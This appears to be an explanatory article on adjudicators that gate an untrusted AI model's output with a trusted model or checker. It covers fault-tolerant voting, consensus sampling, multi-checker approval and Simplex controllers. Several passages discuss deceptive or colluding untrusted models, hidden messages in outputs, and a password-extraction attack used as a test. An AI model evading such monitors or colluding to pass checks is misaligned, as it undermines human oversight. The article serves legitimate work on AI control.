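# Adjudicators that check an untrusted AI model's output against a trusted one

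## What is an adjudicator between a trusted and an untrusted model?

An adjudicator is the part of a computer system that decides whether the system may act on an answer. A system needs one when the answer comes from a model that is good at its task but that users cannot rely on without a check. The adjudicator compares the answer with something more dependable, either a simpler model's answer or the result from a component that only does checking. Software engineers developed the idea in the 1970s, and Airbus built it into flight control computers in the 1980s. Developers now apply it to large language models and other systems that learn from data.

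Suppose a large AI model at a hospital reads a patient's notes and proposes 480 mg of an antibiotic, once a day. The model usually gets doses right, but sometimes it gets one badly wrong, and nobody can predict when. So before the order reaches a nurse, it goes through a small program that the hospital's pharmacists wrote and tested years ago. The program uses the patient's weight, age and kidney function to compute the largest dose it will allow, which for this patient is 300 mg. Because the proposed dose is above that limit, the system blocks the order and shows the standard dose from the hospital's tables instead. It also pages a pharmacist because the gap is so wide.

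The large model here is the *untrusted model*. The pharmacists' program is a *checker* because it checks a proposed dose and need not be able to calculate one. If it did calculate a dose, it would be a *trusted model*. The *adjudicator* is the logic that turns the proposed dose and the checker's verdict into one decision: accept, reject, fall back or escalate. It may be only a few lines of code. The *fallback* is whatever the hospital uses after a rejection. Here it is the standard dose, but in other settings it could be a safe default or no answer. Paging the pharmacist is *escalation*, which means sending a doubtful case to a slower and more reliable check.

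This arrangement can accept a wrong answer. If the model had proposed 280 mg for a patient already taking a drug that makes the antibiotic toxic, the order would have passed, because 280 mg is under the ceiling and the program has no rule about the other drug. The arrangement can also reject a correct answer. Patients with severe burns, for example, often clear antibiotics unusually fast and may well need a dose above the ceiling.

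Two rates describe these errors. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong answers that the checker rejects, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 proposed doses are wrong, the catch rate is 90% and the false alarm rate is 5%. The checker then rejects 36 of the 40 wrong doses and 48 of the 960 correct ones. Of the 916 doses it accepts, 4 are wrong, so the *residual error*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is about 0.4%, compared with 4% without the check. However, more than half of the 84 rejected doses are correct. These false alarms do little harm if the patient gets a standard dose that is nearly as good, but if the patient goes without the drug, they could do more harm than the errors the checker prevents.

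### Origins in fault-tolerant software

Strigini (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, reduces the field to double-checking one's results, and points to an early statement of that principle in Charles Babbage's work of 1837. In the 1970s, engineers began to worry about faults in software. The standard remedy for a failing electronic part was to install three copies and take the majority reading, which works because parts wear out at different times. Software does not wear out. A fault is either present in a program or not, as Simcox (1988) explained in *Software Fault Tolerance*, a memorandum for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, so three copies of a faulty program will give the same wrong answer. Redundant software therefore needs programs of different design, and something has to choose among their outputs.

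A group at Newcastle University invented the *recovery block*. In *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Randell (1978) aimed to handle errors from "residual design inadequacies" as well as occasional hardware malfunctions. In a recovery block, the system saves its current state, runs the preferred program, called the primary, and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result passes, the system discards the saved state and carries on. If it fails, the system restores the saved state, which undoes whatever the faulty program did, and runs the next program, called an alternate, whose result faces the same test. When no alternates remain, the block reports failure. The system also needs a timer so that a program that hangs counts as a failure.

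The alternates can be worse than the primary. For tracking aircraft by radar, Simcox suggests that the primary be a full Kalman filter, a statistical method that weighs each new radar reading against a prediction. The first alternate is a simpler filter that corrects its estimates by fixed proportions, and the second is dead reckoning, which extends the last known course. Simcox also proposes running a new release of a program as the primary and the older, trusted version as the alternate, so that the system reverts automatically if the new release fails the test. This is very close to the hospital's arrangement, which uses a capable new system as the primary and a proven one as the alternate.

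In *N-version programming*, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis introduced in 1977, separate teams write several programs from one specification without talking to each other, preferably with different algorithms and in different languages. All the programs run on the same input, and a decision procedure, in the simplest case a majority vote, picks the output without an acceptance test. Chen and Avižienis hoped that teams working apart would seldom make the same mistake, but later experiments found shared mistakes more often than independence would predict.

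Airliners use a similar scheme. *Tolerance of Design Faults*, by Powell, Arlat and colleagues, describes the flight control computers of the Airbus A320. Each computer has two lanes that run differently designed programs. Both lanes compute an output from the same inputs and check that the other agrees, but only one drives the control surfaces. If the results diverge, the computer isolates its own output and another computer takes over. On the earlier A310, the designers relied more on the crew, who could switch to a standby channel or to manual control. According to Simcox, the aircraft could fly and land with the affected surfaces frozen, but a surface that moved uncontrollably or failed without warning was dangerous. The design made the system less available, but Airbus could accept false alarms for this function because the fallback was safe.

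The word "adjudicator" probably goes back to Anderson (1986), in *A Structured Decision Mechanism for Diverse Software*. Two years later Simcox drew one diagram for both schemes, with several program modules feeding a single adjudicator that may contain either a voter or an acceptance test. Di Giandomenico and Strigini (1990), in *Adjudicators for Diverse-Redundant Components*, justified the separate term by calling the adjudicator "a concept more general than a voter". Usage still varies a little. Powell and colleagues treat the acceptance test itself as the adjudicator of a recovery block, whereas in the hospital example the checker gives a verdict and the adjudicator decides what to do about it. Separating the two is useful because a hospital could keep the same checker and change only the response, for instance by paging a pharmacist after every rejection.

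### Grounds for trust

Anyone who calls a model trusted needs evidence for that claim. The most straightforward evidence is that the model is simple enough for a person to check. For example, a pharmacist can read a page of dosing rules in an afternoon and work through the awkward cases by hand. Simcox wants acceptance tests to be short, simple and smaller than the programs they check, because a faulty test undermines the whole recovery block.

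Formal verification goes further by using mathematical proof, or model checking (an automated search through a system's possible states), to establish that a component has a stated property. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) places this step alongside testing, before a learned model goes into a safety-critical system. The result covers only the stated property, so a proof that the dosing program never allows a dose above its ceiling doesn't show that the ceiling is medically right.

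For learned models, the origin of the training data also matters. Ashmore and colleagues argue that the data take the place of written requirements, because they describe the behaviour that the developers want. Knowing where the data came from and how people labelled them gives an inspector a fair idea of what the model has had a chance to learn. Without that knowledge, the inspector effectively has no specification to check the model against. Ashmore and colleagues also want the developers to test the model on data that they assembled independently of the training set.

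A system's track record is also evidence that it can be trusted. Simcox notes that the A310's system had no reported case of erroneous deployment in 750,000 flying hours up to May 1985. That is good evidence, but it only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If a system runs for *n* hours without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n* per hour, which for the A310 is one failure in 250,000 hours. Even that bound assumes that future use will resemble past use, which is a much bigger assumption for a dosing program when the hospital opens a children's ward.

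All of this tends to favour the weaker model. A program simple enough to read has few rules, small components are easier to prove correct than large ones, and only an old system has a long track record. A large language model does poorly on nearly every criterion, because nobody can read its billions of parameters, its training data include a sizeable part of the web, and its developer may replace it within months. Among the radar trackers, dead reckoning is almost impossible to program wrongly, but it loses the aircraft as soon as the aircraft turns. Still, a more trusted model is not always less capable. The two lanes of an A320 computer do equivalent work, and much of the confidence in them comes from their agreement.

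In some AI safety research, "untrusted" has a stronger meaning and covers models that might deliberately deceive people, as well as models that make mistakes.

### Comparing two answers and judging one

N-version programming and recovery blocks represent two kinds of adjudicator, and the same distinction applies to learned models. The first kind compares two answers. In the hospital example, a simpler model would calculate its own dose, and the adjudicator would accept the large model's proposal if the two doses were within, say, 10% of each other. The second kind judges a single answer, as the pharmacists' program does when it checks only whether 480 mg breaks a rule.

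An advantage of comparison is that it requires little knowledge of the subject. Avižienis regards this as the most fundamental difference between the two schemes: N-version software can use a generic decision procedure, while an acceptance test has to be specific to each service. The same code could compare two doses or two fuel loads, and nobody would have to specify what makes either correct.

The first difficulty is deciding when two answers count as the same. Programs that use different algorithms give slightly different numbers, so the designer has to choose a tolerance. Some problems also have several correct answers. Simcox reports an experiment with sixteen student-written programs for managing parcel deliveries, in which none of the reliability models for N-version programming proved satisfactory for this reason. When an input has more than one correct output, a majority vote can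 make the system less reliable than a single program. Text is even harder to compare, because two good summaries of the same patient's history may not have a sentence in common.

The gap in ability between a trusted and an untrusted model is a more serious problem. N-version schemes tend to assume that all versions do nearly the same job. Simcox considered what would happen if voting replaced the recovery blocks in a study design for London's air traffic control centre, and saw that a Kalman filter and dead reckoning would be hard to reconcile. They disagree because one is better than the other, so a disagreement need not mean that anything has gone wrong. Siding with the trusted model whenever the answers differ doesn't solve the problem, because the output would then always match the trusted model's answer and the more capable untrusted model would add nothing.

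Judging avoids both difficulties. A checker can accept any of several correct answers, including ones it could never have produced. But it needs a criterion, and good criteria are hard to write. The inventors of the recovery block asked only that a test establish whether a result was acceptable, a weaker standard than correctness. Simcox found that many of the tests in the London study only checked the data's type. The equivalent in the hospital would be a program that checks that the dose is a positive number of milligrams. It would have a very low false alarm rate but catch almost no errors. To catch more, a designer has to put more medical knowledge into the test, which then grows towards the size of the thing it checks and loses the simplicity that made it trustworthy.

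Simcox describes an experiment that gives some idea of how hard this is. Eight groups of three student programmers had a week to add checks to programs that decide whether an object on radar calls for an interceptor launch. They found just over half of the 26 known faults, plus six previously unknown ones. Checks written from the specification alone found only a fifth of these. The students found the rest by reading the code and by running tests they designed after reading it, and individual results varied greatly. A week's work by students is only suggestive evidence, but it counts against the assumption that a checker can work well from the question and the answer alone.

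Both families are vulnerable to *false agreement*, in which two models, or a model and its checker, accept the same wrong answer and the error goes undetected. In their review of the field, Powell and colleagues name related faults as a primary cause of failure in both. In N-version programming, the versions share a fault. In recovery blocks, the alternates share one with each other or with the acceptance test. *Using Metamorphic Relations in Redundancy-based Fault/Intrusion Tolerance* (Di Giandomenico, Masetti and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same concern, that dangerous common failures may go unnoticed when redundant components are too similar. If the pharmacists' program and the large model both rely on the same outdated kidney formula, the check will pass every dose that the formula gets wrong.

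Designers can also combine the two approaches. In consensus recovery, all the programs run and vote, and an acceptance test examines their outputs one by one only if the vote produces no agreement. Powell and colleagues describe self-checking pairs in which only one program performs the full function. Its partner may perform the same function less accurately, or run the calculation backwards from the output to see whether it arrives at the original input. A dosing system could do this by predicting the drug concentration that the proposed dose would produce in the patient's blood and comparing it with the concentration the doctor wanted.

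## How can two outputs be turned into one decision?

An adjudicator that compares answers needs a rule for turning them into one output. Boiten (2015) formally defined the common rules in *Diversity and Adjudication* and worked out which properties each has. Suppose three programs calculate a dose for the same patient and return 300, 310 and 480 mg.

| Rule | Result | What the rule guarantees | Weakness |
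|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | None, because all three differ | A value that more than half of the versions return always wins | Small differences between sound versions leave no majority |
| Median (the middle value) | 310 mg | The result stays within the range of the sound values if fewer than half of the versions are faulty | The values must have an order |
| Most cautious value | 300 mg, if less is safer | No version's answer is more cautious than the result | One faulty version that returns 0 mg decides the outcome |
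| Average | 363 mg | If all versions agree, the result is their common answer | One wild value shifts the result |
| Agreement within 10% | None for all three; 279–330 mg if the adjudicator drops the 480 | The result is within 10% of every answer that counts | Someone has to choose the tolerance |

Majority voting only needs a way to tell whether two answers are equal, so it works for diagnoses as well as doses. The median tolerates small differences and still follows a majority when there is one. Choosing the most cautious value can overrule a majority. In Boiten's example, a PhD candidate passes only if every examiner agrees, so one fail outweighs two passes. Someone also has to decide which direction is cautious. For a toxic drug it is usually the lower dose, but too little antibiotic can kill a patient with sepsis.

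When three answers all differ, Boiten suggests that the adjudicator raise an error. Boiten doubts that picking one answer is wise where dependability matters, since at least two of the three must be wrong. After an error, the system can use its fallback or escalate.

Boiten also calculates how much a majority vote can help. If each of three versions is wrong one time in ten and their failures are independent, all three are wrong with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, and exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027. The majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a single version. This assumes that wrong versions return the same wrong answer, as they must on a yes-or-no question. If wrong answers differ, many of those cases produce no majority, so the adjudicator at least detects the problem. If each version is wrong more than half the time, the majority is wrong even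 more often than a single version. The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation, because real versions often fail together.

The calculation also assumes a perfect adjudicator. Boiten warns that a complex adjudicator may defeat the purpose of having several versions, because it can fail too. If a bug in the adjudicator corrupts its output in 1% of cases, the 2.8% error rate rises to about 3.8%, and adding more versions cannot bring it below 1%. An adjudicator without bugs can still combine votes badly. Suppose nine versions vote in three groups of three, and the groups return (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 2) and (1, 2, 2). Five of the nine versions chose 1, but 2 wins in two of the three groups and so wins overall.

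### Voting in vision systems

Recognising traffic signs is a good test of voting because every answer is one label from a fixed list. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, trained three image classifiers with different designs on the same photographs. They used half of 12,630 test images to set the weights for weighted votes and the other half to measure accuracy. On their own, EfficientNetB0 scored 98.13%, VGG16 97.37% and AlexNet 94.17%. A majority vote of the three scored 97.88%, less than EfficientNetB0 alone. Two weaker models can outvote a stronger one, and the design also hurt accuracy by using the answer from AlexNet, the least accurate model, whenever all three disagreed.

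Soft voting raised accuracy to 98.32%. In a soft vote, the adjudicator adds up the probabilities that the models give to each sign and picks the sign with the highest total, so a more confident model has more influence. Gao and colleagues then gave more weight to models that made fewer dangerous mistakes, such as reading a limit of 30 as 80. Accuracy rose to 98.40%, and the number of dangerous mistakes fell to 11, compared with 17 for EfficientNetB0 alone. These differences are small. On about 6,300 images, the gain in accuracy over EfficientNetB0 is roughly 17 signs.

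Their weighted vote on labels, without probabilities, shows how one model can decide every vote. EfficientNetB0 received a weight of 0.573, more than the other two models combined, so its label always decided the result. On a second split of the images, the weighted vote and EfficientNetB0 alone both had 98.16% accuracy and made 16 dangerous mistakes.

Finding objects in a street scene is harder, because models can disagree about how many objects there are. Nagao and Machida (2026) compared three rules for combining detectors' outputs in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, using 2,000 images from a driving simulator. The affirmative rule keeps an object if any detector reports it, the consensus rule if at least half do, and the unanimous rule only if all do. They scored the results by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system finds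 more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones.

The best single detector, RetinaNet, scored 0.588. Under the consensus rule, four detectors scored 0.609, but adding a fifth lowered the score to 0.559. Under the unanimous rule, four detectors scored 0.493 and five scored 0.410, because each added detector may miss something. Nagao and Machida also tested all 21 pairs and all 35 triples from a pool of seven detectors. No triple matched RetinaNet alone under the consensus rule, and no pair or triple matched it under the unanimous rule. The best triple under the affirmative rule scored 0.593. Giving one detector images from several cameras worked even less well. The score fell under every rule, from 0.522 with one camera to below 0.39 with five, partly because the outer cameras could not see everything the central one saw.

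In the same study, at least one of five detectors was right in 95.6% of cases, and all five were right in 62.8%. Any sensible rule for choosing among their answers would have an accuracy between these two figures. The wide gap suggests that the detectors had complementary strengths that simple counting mostly did not use.

### The problem with two versions

An untrusted model and a trusted one give only two outputs, so a majority vote requires both to agree. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Sailors had a rule to carry one or three chronometers, never two, for the same reason.

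A pair is still good at detecting faults. If each version is wrong 10% of the time, independently, both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%. If the adjudicator accepts only answers on which they agree, 1 in 82 accepted answers is wrong, or about 1.2%, even if the two always make the same mistake when both are wrong. That is lower than the 2.8% for a majority of three, but the pair gives no answer in 18% of cases.

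The adjudicator could resolve every disagreement in favor of the trusted model, but its output would then always be the trusted model's answer, just as the weighted vote always followed EfficientNetB0. The stronger model would only add a warning that something may be wrong.

Letting the trusted model win every disagreement can produce more errors than using the untrusted model alone, even though the rule seems cautious. Suppose that across 1,000 cases the untrusted model is wrong 4% of the time and the trusted model 15%, that their errors are independent, and that they never give the same wrong answer. They agree in 816 cases, always correctly. Of the 184 disagreements, only the untrusted model is right in 144, only the trusted model is right in 34, and neither is right in 6. Letting the trusted model win produces 150 errors, almost four times the 40 produced by using the untrusted model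 without any check, because most disagreements come from the trusted model's mistakes.

A system can gain from the stronger model only if it sometimes releases an answer that the trusted model did not give. There are three main ways to allow this:

- With *escalation*, an expert reviews the 184 disagreements. If the expert is always right, no errors remain, but the hospital pays for 184 reviews.
- With an *acceptance test*, a checker judges the untrusted answer whenever the models disagree, and the trusted answer serves as the fallback. With a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and if the checker's mistakes are independent of the models' mistakes, about 17 errors remain.
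- With a *tolerance*, the adjudicator releases the untrusted answer if it is close enough to the trusted one. If the trusted model calculates 300 mg and the untrusted model 325 mg, a 10% tolerance lets the patient have 325 mg.

A tolerance limits the possible benefit as much as the possible harm. The output must stay within 10% of the trusted dose, so a patient with burns who needs 450 mg gains nothing from the better model. For machines that move, engineers often use an acceptance test that checks whether a simple controller could still recover from the proposed action.

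### Deciding whether two texts agree

A tolerance works for doses because the distance between two numbers is easy to calculate. Text has no equally obvious measure of distance. "Stop the warfarin before surgery" and "do not stop the warfarin before surgery" share almost all their words but mean opposite things.

Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, have several small language models answer the same question. The adjudicator calculates each answer's average similarity to the others. If the answer with the highest average scores high enough, the system returns it. Otherwise, the system escalates the question to Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model. The researchers tried several measures of similarity. Some count shared words and phrases. Others use a small learned model, such as one that turns each text into a list of numbers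 that should be similar for texts with similar meanings.

Using 40% of the computation the large model would need to answer everything, the system scored 84.3% on a reading test, compared with 82.7% for the large model. It matched the large model at translating French into English and came close to it at summarising news. It also answered reading questions in 163 milliseconds instead of 410 while keeping 98% of the large model's quality. On TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge from memory, it scored 75.0%, compared with 80.7% for the large model. Small models may well give the same plausible answer when none of them has learned the fact.

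These results show that agreement in meaning is informative enough for deciding when to spend more on a question, but not for a safety check. The component that decides whether two texts agree is now a learned model that makes its own errors, which is the kind of complexity Boiten warned about.

Another option is to avoid comparing text. deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, suggest reducing each output to a common set of choices, such as a category or a command like "brake", and voting on those. Two treatment plans could become two short records of drug, dose and duration. This makes the comparison simple again, but anything the records leave out goes unchecked. deVadoss and Artzt also recommend using four models to tolerate one faulty model, or 3*f* + 1 to tolerate *f*. Three models would be enough to tolerate one faulty model if they all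 reported to one reliable voter. A fourth is necessary when the models have to reach agreement by exchanging messages, because a malicious model can send different answers to different partners.

### Consensus sampling

*Consensus sampling* takes one text and compares how likely each model was to write it. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir designed the method for harms that no inspection of the output can reliably find, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture or a security hole hidden in a long program (*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, 2025).

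The method relies on the way language models work. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the model would write a particular text in full. The designer starts with *k* models and assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, without knowing which. The designer also sets a maximum number of rounds, *R*. The algorithm then works as follows:

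1. It picks one of the *k* models at random, and that model writes an answer.
2. It calculates the probability that each of the *k* models would have written exactly that answer.
3. It divides the average of the *s* smallest probabilities by the average of all *k*. The result is never more than 1, and the algorithm releases the answer with that probability.
4. If it does not release the answer, it starts again. After *R* rounds without a release, it abstains, which means that it gives no answer.

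With two models, at least one of them safe, *k* = 2 and *s* = 1. Suppose that one model writes a certain unsafe answer with probability 0.20 and the other with probability 0.001. A random choice between the models produces that answer with probability (0.20 + 0.001) / 2 = 0.1005. The algorithm then releases it with probability 0.001 / 0.1005, or about 1%. The overall probability of release in each round is therefore 0.1005 × (0.001 / 0.1005) = 0.001, the smaller of the two models' probabilities. The same is true of any answer in this setup. If the models write a harmless answer with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25, each round releases it with probability 0.25, so the rule hardly affects answers that both models would readily give.

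Over all *R* rounds, the chance of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. With ten rounds, the method returns the unsafe answer in the example at most 1% of the time, compared with about 10% for a random choice between the models. The bound holds for every set of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to define in advance what counts as unsafe. It is only useful if the safe models are very safe. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk on the method, Kalai (2025) gives the example of models that users can trick perhaps 5% of the time. With ten rounds, the bound would be 50%, which is almost no guarantee. A well-behaved model should be far less than 5% likely to hide a message in a picture by chance, so the bound is much more useful for harms of this kind.

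The method keeps its guarantee by sometimes abstaining. For two models with *s* = 1, let *Z* be the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities. *Z* measures how much the models overlap, from 0 if they never give the same answer to 1 if they behave identically. The chance of abstaining after *R* rounds is (1 − *Z*)^*R*. With ten rounds, an overlap of 0.4 gives an abstention rate of 0.6%, but an overlap of 0.01 gives 90%. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and that the overlap can shrink exponentially as answers get longer. The method is more promising for yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas than for essays.

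The method also needs the output probabilities of every model. Soiffer and colleagues point out that many leading models are available only through interfaces that don't expose the models' internals. A hospital that receives only text from its supplier could not carry out step 2.

Consensus sampling with one trusted and one untrusted model has a milder form of the two-version problem. The system rarely releases a brilliant answer that the weaker model would almost never have written. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. They suggest letting the large models pass short hints to a small trusted model, which then writes the answer.

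A test of consensus sampling used pictures from three sources. Two were the same image model running normally, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no such picture in 30 trials, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With so few trials, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12%. The two normal sources were also identical, so the test did not cover normal sources with little overlap.

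*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports simulations in which consensus sampling abstained about 72% of the time even when most models were safe. It proposes a variant that never abstains. After *R* failed rounds, the variant returns one of the candidates that came closest to release. In these simulations, 83% of the variant's outputs came from safe models, compared with about 72% of the answers that consensus sampling released. The paper lists a "safe rate" of 20% for consensus sampling because that figure counts every abstention as a failure. When the unsafe models colluded, 68% of the variant's outputs came from safe models, compared with roughly 9% of the answers that consensus sampling released.

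The theory behind the variant is less convincing. Its safety proof treats the chance of *R* failed rounds as negligible, but all *R* rounds failed in most of the simulated runs, which is when consensus sampling abstains. Kalai and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, any method that never abstains multiplies the safe models' risk by at least 1/*Z*. When the overlap *Z* is 0.01, that is a factor of 100.

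### Approval by several checkers

Votes can also come from checkers that each judge a single answer. In a 2026 workshop paper, *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol had one language model write an answer and *n* copies of a checking model vote on it. If at least *k* approve, the system releases the answer. Otherwise the first model writes a new one and the checkers vote again. The copies can disagree because language models choose their words partly at random.

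In one task, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong solution. Without checkers, the model ended with a wrong answer 62% of the time. In the other task, an attacker tried to get a password from a customer service bot running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and succeeded 22% of the time without checkers. Watts and Sokol used six checkers, released an answer only if at least four approved it, and ran each system until it had released 1,000 answers. The share of wrong maths answers fell to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer, and the system had to generate 2,405 answers to release 1,000. The bot revealed the password in 3.2% of released replies.

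If the checkers vote independently and each approves an answer with probability *a*, the chance of at least *k* approvals from *n* checkers is the sum of C(*n*, *i*) × *a*^*i* × (1 − *a*)^(*n*−*i*) for *i* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* checkers from *n*. In the maths task, a single checker approved 73% of correct answers and 21% of wrong ones. If four of six checkers must approve, about 80% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones should pass, leaving a residual error of about 4%. If three must approve, 95% and 11% should pass, leaving a residual error of 15.5%. Watts and Sokol predict 15.5% for four approvals, and the password task shows the same mismatch. The experiments therefore probably released answers with only three approvals. If so, the stated threshold of four would be safer than the results suggest, though it would also reject more correct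 answers.

Watts and Sokol also extrapolate to much lower error rates. By their more careful estimate, each tenfold cut in the error rate adds about 10 to 13 times the cost of one unchecked answer, so an error rate of one in a trillion would cost between 109 and 160 times as much as no checking. They base this estimate on 100 sample answers in one task and 50 in the other. It also assumes that the answer the checkers approve most often is safe, which they admit nobody can fully guarantee. Copies of one model tend to share blind spots. If a wrong answer persuades them more often than any correct answer does, adding checkers and raising the threshold will make the system more likely to release that wrong answer.

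## How does a simple controller keep a complex one safe?

The *Simplex architecture* is a design for moving machines that accepts a proposed action only if a simple controller could still recover from it. The *advanced controller* is the untrusted model, often a neural network, and it normally steers the machine. The *baseline controller* is the trusted model. Engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe under stated conditions, and it might only apply the brakes. The *decision module* is the adjudicator. It passes on the advanced controller's commands until one would put the machine where the baseline controller could not keep it safe, and then it switches to the baseline controller. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work with AI agents, credits the pattern to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha.

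The two controllers need not do the same job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex. A drone's advanced controller might plan a route across a city while its baseline controller can only land. This limitation does not matter until the drone is about to enter a situation from which it could no longer land safely.

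### Which states can a machine recover from?

A machine's *state* is a list of numbers, such as position and speed, that describes it at one moment. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states that break no safety rule now from the smaller set of states in which the machine can keep obeying the rules. A car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. A decision module that waited for the collision would act too late.

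In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) define the baseline controller's *recoverable region* as the largest set of safe states in which the baseline controller's command always leads to another state in the set. A machine that starts in the region therefore stays safe for as long as the baseline controller runs, so the decision module only has to look one step ahead. It works out where the advanced controller's command would take the machine and switches to the baseline controller if that state is outside the region.

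For a car approaching a wall, the baseline controller can apply full braking. A car with speed *v* and deceleration *a* stops in *v*²/(2*a*). At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, that is 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres. If half a second can pass between a check and the brakes taking effect, the car covers another 10 metres at a steady speed in that time, so it needs 35 metres in all.

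But the decision module must also allow for the untrusted controller accelerating during that half second. If the car can gain 3 metres per second every second, it could travel 10.4 metres in that time and reach 21.5 metres per second, then need another 28.9 metres to stop. The module therefore has to trigger full braking while the wall is still 39.3 metres away. That distance is 13.6 metres at half the starting speed and 77.4 metres at one and a half times the starting speed.

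The delay also affects what engineers can prove. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues used a theorem prover at NASA to verify Simplex designs for drones. In one design, a drone follows another and must not get too close. The proof required the interval between checks to be no longer than the time the drone needs to brake from its maximum speed to its minimum. The researchers found this requirement only while working on the proof.

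A system of this kind, in which the advanced controller was the human pilot, saved a student flying an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. Hobbs and colleagues report that the student passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

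The requirements for that system put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. To learn when a rescue would be unwelcome, researchers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, they classed an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it started with 1.5 seconds or more to spare. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. A more cautious design could therefore have saved fewer people.

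### Checking plans instead of proving the controller

For complicated machines, it can be very hard to prove that a baseline controller is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop the proof and check each plan while the machine is running. The system repeats these steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
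2. The baseline controller writes a full plan that begins with this command and is meant to end somewhere safe, such as a stop at the side of the road.
3. The decision module predicts what would happen under the plan. If the machine would stay safe throughout and for ever afterwards, the module stores the plan in place of the old one.
4. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the old plan.
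5. The machine carries out the next command in the stored plan.

The machine stays safe because it starts with a safe plan, the decision module replaces that plan only with another safe one, and what remains of a safe plan after one step is still safe. Both controllers can therefore be wrong without causing an accident, but the engineers have to trust the decision module and its model of how the machine moves.

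Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16s that started around a circle and flew straight for the opposite side, so they would all meet in the middle. The baseline controller used neural networks from a collision avoidance system designed for two aircraft. The first stored plan had every aircraft fly in clockwise circles forever. They set a minimum separation of 1,500 feet and compared Black-Box Simplex with the neural networks alone.

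| Aircraft | Closest approach, neural networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the neural networks forced much larger detours, while Black-Box Simplex overrode the direct routes only as far as the limit required. The main weakness of the test is that the simulated aircraft moved exactly as the decision module's model predicted, which real aircraft in gusty wind would not do. In a separate test with seven ground robots, the researchers allowed for sensor errors and disturbances by computing every position each robot might reach. The computation took about two milliseconds, fast enough for a check at every step.

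### Handing control back and retraining

In the original Simplex design, once the simple controller took over, the advanced controller stayed off until somebody turned it back on. A delivery robot built this way would be safe but not very useful, because after braking once it would wait for a technician. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex returns control to the neural network automatically and retrains it to make fewer mistakes of the same kind.

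The condition for returning control has to be stricter than the condition for taking it away, or the two controllers would keep swapping. Phan and colleagues' small rover has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and can stop from that speed in 0.2 metres. When the rover is moving at top speed, the baseline controller takes over if the next step would bring it within 0.41 metres of an obstacle, a distance that includes safety margins. The neural network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away.

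While the baseline controller drives, the neural network keeps proposing commands, but the rover does not carry them out. The training program penalises any command that would have left the recoverable region. The baseline controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the network about 71,000 training updates. The researchers tested the network without its backup from 1,000 starting points, before and after this retraining. The number of runs in which the decision module would have stepped in fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the improvement might be smaller on new ground.

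Their other main test was an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The baseline controller turns the pump off, because no controller can remove insulin the patient has already received. When the researchers deliberately undertrained the network, it reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining, it did so in none. But the guarantee covers only low blood sugar. Turning off the pump does nothing about high blood sugar, which is also dangerous, so this fallback is safe only for a limited time.

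### Assurance levels in aviation

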